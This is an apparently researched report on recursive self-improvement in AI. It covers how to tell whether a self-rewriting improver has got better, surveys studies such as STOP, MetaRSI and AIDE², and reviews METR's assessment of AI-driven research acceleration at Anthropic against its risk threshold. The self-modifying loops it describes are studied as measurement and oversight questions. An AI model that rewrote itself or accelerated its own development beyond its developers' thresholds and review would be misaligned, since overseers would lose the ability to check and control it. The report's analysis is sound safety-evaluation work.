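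The results support the narrower conclusion that today's leading models, working alone on small budgets, make real but partial improvements to many parts of AI development and very little progress on pre-training. METR (2026) did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, would enable fully automated AI research, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put it below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. These findings don't rule out a partial self-improvement loop that includes people. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna from a fairly vague prompt, and AI may already be speeding up a laboratory's work without being able to do all of it.

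Scores on RSI Bench are also rising quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 29.7%, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about a month earlier. Such gains will be harder to interpret if developers train their models on similar tasks. Chi and colleagues designed their scoring partly so that it could serve as a reward in training, and *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many practice tasks. This training might produce agents that are better at research in general, or only at short, well-specified research tasks. Scale plans to keep adding new tasks, which could help distinguish these outcomes if it also runs the older models on them.

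## How could one show that the improvement process itself has improved?

A loop can produce a much better system without getting any better at improving systems. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that made it. They distinguish five claims and set out the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
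|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final system beats the first | An audit of both systems on unused tasks, with an independent grader and equal evaluation budgets | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up over the rounds | Audits of the versions kept along the way, all on the same tasks | Development scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
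| Repeatability: new runs of the loop also produce gains | Audits of two or more independent runs of the whole loop, with the spread between them | Repeated tests of one final system |
| Better improver: a later improver achieves more than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final system, or permission to edit the improver |
| Compounding: the advantage of later improvers keeps growing | A series of swap tests, with the total cost | A few successful rounds, or accelerating development scores |

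A loop with a fixed improver can meet the first three standards, and many useful systems do. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is not. For example, a later improver can be better than an earlier one even in a run whose gains have stalled, perhaps because the system is close to the maximum score.

An audit at the end of a run can show that a system has improved without showing that progress has almost stopped. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite ECG-RSI, which improves a model that reads electrocardiograms. Over three rounds, the model's error rate on the data that guided the loop fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. The gains on seven external benchmarks were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when results on three of the benchmarks got worse.

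### Why one run cannot show a better improver

Suppose an early round of a loop raises a system's score by 0.1 and a later round raises it by 0.8. The larger gain alone does not show that the improver has become better, because the system has also changed, and the later version may have been easier to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate this with two systems, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver raises the score by 0.1 on average when it starts from A and by 0.8 when it starts from B. For example, B might be a capable agent that fails only because its answers are in the wrong format, while A lacks the ability itself. If the earlier improver starts from A and the later one from B, the later improver seems better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Checking that A and B had the same score would not reveal the problem.

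The table compares this explanation with the opposite one, in which the improver makes all the difference.

| Pairing | Occurs in the run? | Gain if only the system matters | Gain if only the improver matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver, system A | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Earlier improver, system B | No | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Later improver, system A | No | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Later improver, system B | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |

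The explanations agree about everything that happens in the run and disagree only about the pairings that never occur.

More runs may not help. Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on system s. If the state of the system completely determines its improver, so that I = φ(s), then every run provides information only about g(s, φ(s)). For any set of results, there is a rival explanation in which the improver has no effect:

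g̃(s, I) = g(s, φ(s)) for every improver I

This predicts exactly the same data, however many runs there are. Most real loops don't fully satisfy the assumption, because random differences between runs could leave the same system with two different improvers, which would allow a comparison. But a loop that edits its improver only through its own accepted changes comes close.

The same confusion can make an improver look worse than it is. Gains often shrink as a system approaches its ceiling, even if the improver is getting better, so a flattening performance curve doesn't show that the improver has stopped improving.

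### How a swap test works

A swap test supplies the missing pairings by giving two improvers the same system to work on:

1. Save an earlier and a later improver, and choose a starting system.
2. Make identical copies of that system, so that only the improver differs.
3. Give both improvers the same budget, and state which resources are equal. Two improvers that make the same number of proposals can still use very different amounts of computing power.
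4. Let each improver work on its copy, and repeat the experiment to see how much the results vary.
5. Audit the resulting systems on tasks that played no part in the work.
6. Subtract the earlier improver's average gain from the later one's.

The result estimates g(s, later) − g(s, earlier) for the chosen system s and may not hold for other systems. For example, an improver could have become much better at repairing crude harnesses but no better at refining good ones, so a test on a crude harness would overstate its overall improvement. Averaging over several starting systems gives a more general estimate, if they include some as advanced as those the loop will work on next.

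The requirement for identical copies rules out some comparisons that look like swap tests. In the *Hyperagents* transfer experiment, the task-solving code moved to the new domain along with the improver, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count it as a swap test.

A more common design compares a loop that can change its improver with one that cannot. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did this by having the original agent make all the edits in one version. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a whole run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the improvers are no longer working on the same one. A lucky early change in one run could make its system easier to improve, and the run would keep that advantage even if its improver were no better.

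To show compounding, a researcher would need swap tests across several generations. Suppose four successive improvers start from the same system with the same budget and gain 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. Each improves on its predecessor by a growing margin. If the gains were 4, 7, 9 and 10, each new improver would still be better, but by a shrinking margin. Since a point may not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on a scale, it would be safer to measure how large a budget each improver needs to bring the same system up to the same score.

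### How often do researchers report this evidence?

Chen, Zhu and Zheng read the full text of studies on recursive self-improvement. Of the 173 preprints they found, 114 ran an improvement loop and evaluated the result, and 90 of those described their own system as recursive self-improvement. The survey records 30 items for each study, including its claims, which tasks guided the loop and how the result was tested.

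A language model coded the studies first and gave a supporting passage for each entry. A person then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader, who did not know which answers were whose, sided with the person on 174 of them, so the model's coding was noticeably unreliable. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the corrected entries for the sample and clarified their rules for the rest, but no person checked most of the other entries individually. One study in the sample later proved ineligible, and 22 of the remaining 29 called their own system recursive self-improvement.

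| Finding | All 90 studies | Human-checked sample of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Audited two or more runs of the loop | 22% | 14% |
| Presented a broader scope than they tested | 30% | 55% |

The sample is small, but it suggests that the full survey rates the studies too favorably, especially on scope. The last row also counts ambitions that authors mention only as motivation, so it is not a rate of false claims. For example, a paper might open with the prospect of AI that improves itself in every science and then report results on coding tests.

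Repeated runs are rare, probably because they are expensive. In 66 of the 90 studies (73%), the researchers reported a single run or did not state how many they had done. Other gaps would be less expensive to fix. In 27 of the 45 studies that claimed accumulating gains, the researchers audited the system at several points in the run. Only 10 of the 90 studies reported development and audit scores for the same rounds, although this is the most direct way to see whether the two are diverging.

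Twenty-six studies claimed a better improver, and 23 of them reported a relevant comparison. Only four ran a swap test with matched budgets. Three others started both improvers from the same system but did not state that their budgets were equal. Seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one, and nine made some other comparison, such as freezing the evaluator. The proposed method won in 22 of the 23 comparisons, but most of them could not isolate the improver, and researchers may be less inclined to publish a comparison that their method loses.

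These figures on improvers are more reliable than most of the survey, because a separate person coded every relevant study without seeing the earlier entries. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. The search missed work that avoids the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 20 well-known works selected by another survey. Eight of those claimed a better improver, and only one had run a matched swap test.

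### STOP: an improver that rewrites itself

That one was *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), which is also among the four studies in the main survey. Its improver is a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also be its own input. Each new version comes from the rule

I(t) = I(t−1)[ û, I(t−1), L ]

where I(t) is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û measures how good an improver is. The value of û depends on how much the improver raises the scores of solutions to other tasks. A version therefore does well by making other programs better, not by solving a task directly.

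This comes close to making the swap test part of the loop. The researchers gave the improver from each round the same held-out tasks and the same initial solutions. The later improver did better when the language model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. All three models are now far behind the best, so the result is little evidence of what a current model could do. But it does show that whether a self-improvement procedure produces a better improver can depend on the model.

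Success at improving other programs is still indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement. STOP relies on the intuition that an improver good at this will also be good at improving itself, and that picking the best improver for one round will lead to better results over many rounds. Both ideas are plausible, but a developer would have to test them separately.

### MetaRSI: 7.2 points against 4.9

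*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. Its system improves an AI agent by creating training data, editing the harness and training the model's weights. A scheduler decides the order of these steps and can rewrite the instructions for each one. After a term, which is a complete cycle with a fixed budget, a "meta-agent" reads the record of what worked and revises the scheduler's instructions. The model being improved, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all of these roles, so no stronger model supplies the ideas.

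The first term raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points. Tan and colleagues then made two copies of the improved system. The original improver worked on one and the improver revised by the meta-agent worked on the other, with the same budget and the same sealed test tasks. Averaged over five runs and four benchmarks, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, a difference of 2.3 points. The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by margins ranging from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, to 3.3 on competition mathematics. The mathematics benchmark had at most 60 problems, so its 3.3-point lead amounts to about two extra problems per run.

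This is good evidence of a better improver for this system. It is less certain how well the result would carry over to other systems, because the meta-agent had just read a full record of attempts to improve the same model on the same benchmarks. Some of the advantage may come from knowing that model's weaknesses, which would help little with another model. A swap test that started from a different model, or used benchmarks outside the first term, could separate this knowledge from a general skill at improving systems. Tan and colleagues also counted the meta-agent's budget separately, so the equal budgets do not include the resources used to produce the better improver.

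They continued both versions for five terms in all. The totals in the table include the first term.

| | Without revisions by the meta-agent | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Gain in term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain after five terms | 20.7 | 26.2 |

The total gap widened every term, which Tan and colleagues describe as compounding. But the lead within a single term fell from 2.3 points to 0.7, although it rose from about 1.5 to 2 when measured as a ratio. Neither measure shows whether the improver's advantage was growing, because only term 2 was a swap test. By term 5 the two improvers were working on different systems, and the one with revisions had the higher score and probably less room for improvement.

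The gains per term shrank in both versions, so improvement did not accelerate in either. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a limit of the system, which can bring out, rearrange and store abilities that the model already has but must get new knowledge from outside.

Another of the four swap tests shows why the final audit matters as much as the matched start: a swap test can give the wrong answer if the grader shares the biases of the loop. In a system called MASS, a later version of a model was better than the original at designing workflows for agents. But model judges scored the gains, and one of the two external judges had also generated the practice tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the results were flat on two benchmarks with executable tests.

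### AIDE²: a test that could not decide

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used one AI agent to improve another that itself does AI research. In their system, AIDE², the inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving another agent's harness. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a rewrite if the new agent gets a higher average score on hidden data. In eight days the outer agent made 99 proposals, seven of which became the new best version. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years.

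The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run, which is strong evidence that the product improved. The loop also worked more than once, since two further complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. But the human-built agent was the outer agent throughout, so the improver never changed, and the main run could not show whether the agents it discovered would have been better improvers.

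Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call an ignition test. The starting system was AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run. AIDE₄₇ was also the outer agent in three 50-step runs, and the human-built agent was the outer agent in three others. The average final score was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the runs varied too much to support a conclusion about speed. Srikanth and colleagues report the comparison as inconclusive.

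A small calculation shows how hard it is to do better. If σ is the standard deviation of final scores between runs and δ is the true difference between the improvers, then an ordinary 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

runs per improver. Suppose final scores typically vary by 0.01 and the better improver adds 0.005. Each improver then needs about 64 runs. With only three runs each, a difference would have to be about three times the standard deviation to be detected as often. The ignition test already required about three times as many proposals as the eight-day main run, and its final scores came from the same tasks that guided selection. Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive test would need both more runs and an audit of every final agent on external benchmarks, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

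The test does show that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse at the job than an agent that people had spent two years developing, and a very large advantage for either would probably have been visible. Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement about the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*. They conclude that, in limited settings, systems have improved the way they produce later updates, but nobody has yet established that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

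### Judging an agent by its descendants

A self-improving system with hundreds of candidate agents cannot run dozens of swap tests on each one. To choose which agents to build on, such systems usually favour those with the highest benchmark scores, on the assumption that a better coding agent will also be better at editing itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this assumption often fails in coding agents. A high-scoring agent can produce weak descendants, while a lower-scoring one can start a stronger line. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch", where metaproductivity means an agent's potential for self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some independent support, since twice in the line leading to its best agent, an agent scored lower than its parent.

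Their Huxley-Gödel Machine instead scores an agent by the combined benchmark performance of its descendants. This measure is called clade metaproductivity (CMP), after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent P solves 50% of tasks and its descendants average 46%, while agent Q solves 44% and its descendants average 52%. A loop guided by CMP would build on Q, even though P itself scores higher.

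An agent's true CMP depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system must estimate it from those it has already produced and tested. According to The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, the system continually chooses between creating new agents and testing existing ones further. Pooling results across a family of agents reduces noise in the estimate. If ten descendants have each attempted 20 tasks, the system has 200 results to use, although related agents tend to make similar mistakes.

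The measure is linked in theory to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, whose proofs must also account for the later rewrites each choice would make possible. Wang, Piękos and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could simulate the Gödel machine's behaviour. This guarantee does not extend to a system that estimates CMP from a few tested descendants.

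CMP cannot replace a swap test, because an agent that edits itself is both the improver and the thing being improved. Q's descendants might be strong because Q is good at making changes, or because Q's code was unusually easy to improve. The difference doesn't matter for choosing where to search next. But to find out whether Q is the better improver, a researcher would have to give P and Q identical copies of a third agent and compare how much each improves its copy.

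## How do developers measure whether AI is speeding up their own progress?

A company that uses AI to build AI can only compare its recent pace of progress with its earlier pace and estimate how much of the difference is due to AI. It cannot run a swap test on itself, because it cannot rerun the past year with the same staff and computers but without AI. One of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on both the comparison and the estimate.

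### A threshold defined by speed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. An acceleration counts as dramatic if both of these conditions hold:

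- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. The comparison is with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, rather than to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

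Anthropic counts the rate of progress as doubled if one year brings the progress that used to take two. In its policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together have the effect of 9 times as much computing power. At double the rate, the combined effect in a year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

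Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report on the model if the public version omits important information. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The definition of the threshold doesn't specify a metric for overall capabilities, so someone has to choose one.

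### What METR was allowed to see

The most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

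The data included benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to use those models itself. METR worked from records and interviews, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the published assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could describe where a redaction mattered without revealing the content. It also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publication might not have settled the question.

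### The slope of a capability index

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that the AECI uses Epoch's method but adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores link the internal data to Epoch's public data, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with its public index. Outsiders also can't check whether the internal benchmarks are sound.

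To look for acceleration, an analyst can fit two straight lines that meet at a time T:

index = a + b(t − T) before T, and a + c(t − T) after T

Here, t is the date, a is the index at T, and b and c are the points gained per year before and after T. The ratio c/b shows how much faster the index has risen since T. METR compared progress after October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Bot Mutiny summarises the results.

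| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in the models' scores and not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty also gave different results, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem of unequal intervals, since a claim of acceleration is about the distances between models. On the AECI alone, it would be hard to rule out either a slight acceleration or a near tripling.

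METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and mean that the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

### A faster pace or a single jump?

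One unusually good model can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and a much larger model adds an extra 10 points at once. The index gains 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, even if other improvements continue at the usual pace. The next year it would gain 15 again.

Anthropic's public models allow a similar explanation, because Claude Mythos, a model family above its previous largest models, scored well above the earlier trend. The unreleased models make this explanation harder to maintain. One, which Anthropic calls Model 2, appeared stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and kept the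 index rising quickly after the jump.

A jump and a faster pace could also have happened together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and a slope afterwards that was 1.63 times the earlier one, and this version also matched the points quite well. The internal models therefore support a lasting acceleration, but they do not show that the pace has doubled.

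### The same break at another company

The trend could also have changed for reasons other than AI assistance. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but sped up similarly in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore reflect the same change in training, adopted on a large scale a year later.

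Other evidence shows that a training method can change the trend by itself. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each one predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently driven by reasoning models. But Lewis argues in *General capability* that a shared measurement error could explain the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's task-length measure, in which case the two do not confirm each other.

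The explanations imply different long-term trends. If a new training method caused Anthropic's break, the index could keep rising in a steeper but straight line, as OpenAI's did. If help from AI caused it, better models should tend to make the line steeper still, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. A year of data with a few models is too little to tell a straight line from one that gradually steepens.

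### How METR estimated AI's share

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. With a pace of 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, not the output of a statistical model. METR first looked for other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not explain the change. METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. nostalgebraist's explanation could therefore be right about how the acceleration began.

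The interviewees gave differing accounts of AI's contribution. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The redactions hide most of METR's reasons for its own figure, so outsiders can't judge how it weighed these accounts.

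Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that 80% is too high. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and this is separate from the power used for the final training of a model. Tadepalli uses a simple model of progress in algorithms and other software:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, experiments take less labour to prepare, which gives the company a reason to buy more computing power to run them. If Anthropic increases its experiment compute by the same factor K, progress becomes K times as fast, with 55% of the credit going to labour and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, applies this split to METR's 80% share for AI, which leaves 44% for AI and 36% for experiment compute.

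This calculation depends on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, and it assumes that extra compute does not get more expensive as the company uses more. Barlark notes that rising costs would increase AI's share, although they would have to rise steeply to bring it back to METR's 80%. The argument still shows a gap in the public case, because ruling out faster growth in training compute does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

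The meaning of a "share" is also unclear when two inputs depend on each other. Suppose AI makes labour three times as productive and Anthropic triples its experiment compute, so software progress becomes three times as fast. Without the AI, progress would be only 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 times the old pace, so removing AI eliminates 68% of the gain. Without the extra compute, it would be 3^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times, so removing compute eliminates 58%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more valuable. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had made it worth buying, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain.

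### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Developers often ask their own employees how much AI helps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers. Most of its tests of autonomous work were already saturated. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey:

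- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 had chosen it, each might have thought the chance was 40%.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to help rule a threshold in or out.
- Five people initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their replies, which could have created pressure to give a lower estimate.

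One of the five never answered the key question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research.

METR also objected that Anthropic had asked about the wrong milestone. Progress might accelerate enormously without full automation if AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction of research. The July 2026 policy covers this possibility with a separate condition for acceleration.

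By October, Anthropic employees were estimating on average, in informal Slack polls, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer would be hard to interpret, because people may think mainly of the tasks where AI helps most. If a researcher spends half the day writing code and AI makes that part 12 times faster, the whole day's work becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

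Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to an earlier estimate of a fourfold productivity gain by suggesting a stricter question. Would Anthropic be just as well off if it had no AI, but all its technical staff could do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour? Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that AI was yet that useful.

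Measures of activity have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code output per engineer also rose after four flat years. These figures show a large change in how people work, but code can be unnecessary, and running ten times as many experiments need not produce ten times as many useful results.

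### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

METR also read the private version of the report, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from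 Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that METR's findings meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's view, the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and AI is probably the main reason it remains so fast. Anthropic had just said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

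Cotra also works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double overall progress. Take, for example, the growth rates in Anthropic's policy. If computing power still grows threefold but the combined effect must grow 81-fold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of 3 times. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour improves, labour must become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

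This is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak confirmation. Cotra's range before the last adjustment is 4 to 9, and with more compute for experiments, less help from AI would be required. A sceptic who finds a tenfold gain implausible could also use the same calculation to conclude that AI cannot have doubled overall progress.

Under the policy's wording, the answer is less clear than the headline figure suggests. METR used average progress from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period, so a baseline taken from its fastest stretch could give a ratio below 1.9. However, an expected doubling is enough, and AI's role in it only has to be plausible. Even Tadepalli's 44% might count as substantial. Cotra's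 conclusion is a reasonable reading of the policy, but the available measurements cannot distinguish an acceleration of 1.7 from one of 2.1, and the threshold falls between them.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it, which it records or estimates for each task in a large set. It then tests which of those tasks a model can do. The model itself may finish much faster or slower than people do.

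METR finds the time horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^k

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If k = 1 and h is 12 hours, a 12-hour task has even odds. A 3-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, and a 48-hour task has a 20% chance. The horizon at 80% reliability is then a quarter of the usual one.

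Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR previously estimated that they doubled every seven months. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

Time horizons have grown too long for the existing tasks to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans about 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The interval is this wide because there were few very long tasks and the model already succeeded on most of the others. If a model solves five of ten long tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

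Long tasks are also expensive to time. METR can pay several people to try a one-hour task, but each attempt at a month-long task takes an expert a month. Cotra notes that METR estimated the times for long tasks more often than it measured them. If all of these estimates were twice as long as they should be, a time horizon that depended on them would be too, which would look like about four months of extra progress.

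### Why capabilities became harder to measure

METR addressed these problems in an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues also report robustness checks, explain how they estimate difficulty, and give diagnostics for the time horizons.

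Such diagnostics matter more as models improve. An analyst can check whether the fitted curve matches actual success rates at each task length, since a curve that fits short tasks well can still be wrong for long ones. They can also recalculate the horizon without the longest tasks, or with different estimates of how long people would need. If removing a handful of tasks changes the horizon from 20 hours to 60, the data contain little information about the model's limit.

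Benchmarks also favour work with a clear answer, and longer tasks do not solve this problem. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics because a program can check the results. Choosing a promising research direction is much harder to score, and finding out whether the choice was good may take months. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic likewise applies to well-specified tasks.

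Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI may handle much shorter tasks in real research than METR time horizons indicate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that AI handles in research at the two companies with estimates of METR time horizons for the same models. At 80% reliability, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

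Naam derived those time horizons from capability index scores instead of direct tests, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than length. But if the gap is mostly real, a developer's benchmark scores could accelerate while its research sped up far less.

METR's update therefore includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they had to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged none of them useful. The result reflects one organisation's standards, but a self-improving system would need to design useful evaluations if it exhausted the tests people had given it.

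## Does self-improvement really require reliable measurement?

The claim that self-improvement requires reliable measurement may mean that self-improvement is impossible, slower, or unsafe without it. A system that improved despite poor measurement would show that self-improvement isn't impossible without reliable measurement, but it would be weak evidence about speed and no evidence about safety.

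### The test as a ceiling

The argument that self-improvement requires reliable measurement starts from the fact that most loops keep only higher-scoring candidates. Such a loop cannot select for anything its test misses, and it cannot select at all once every candidate gets full marks. Iacob and colleagues conclude that the quality of the test limits how capable a self-improving agent can become. Their paper-writing agents stalled under a fixed evaluator and got further when the evaluators improved too.

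An AI system's abilities can improve beyond what its tests can measure, so self-improvement does not strictly require reliable measurement. Suppose a coding agent learns to search large repositories and so solves all 100 tasks in its test suite. The same skill may also help it with harder tasks outside the suite. But the test limits further selection, because a loop whose candidates all score the same can only choose among them at random.

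Some tests also have much higher ceilings than others. An exam has a maximum mark, but two versions of a chess program can play each other however strong they become.

### When is learning guaranteed?

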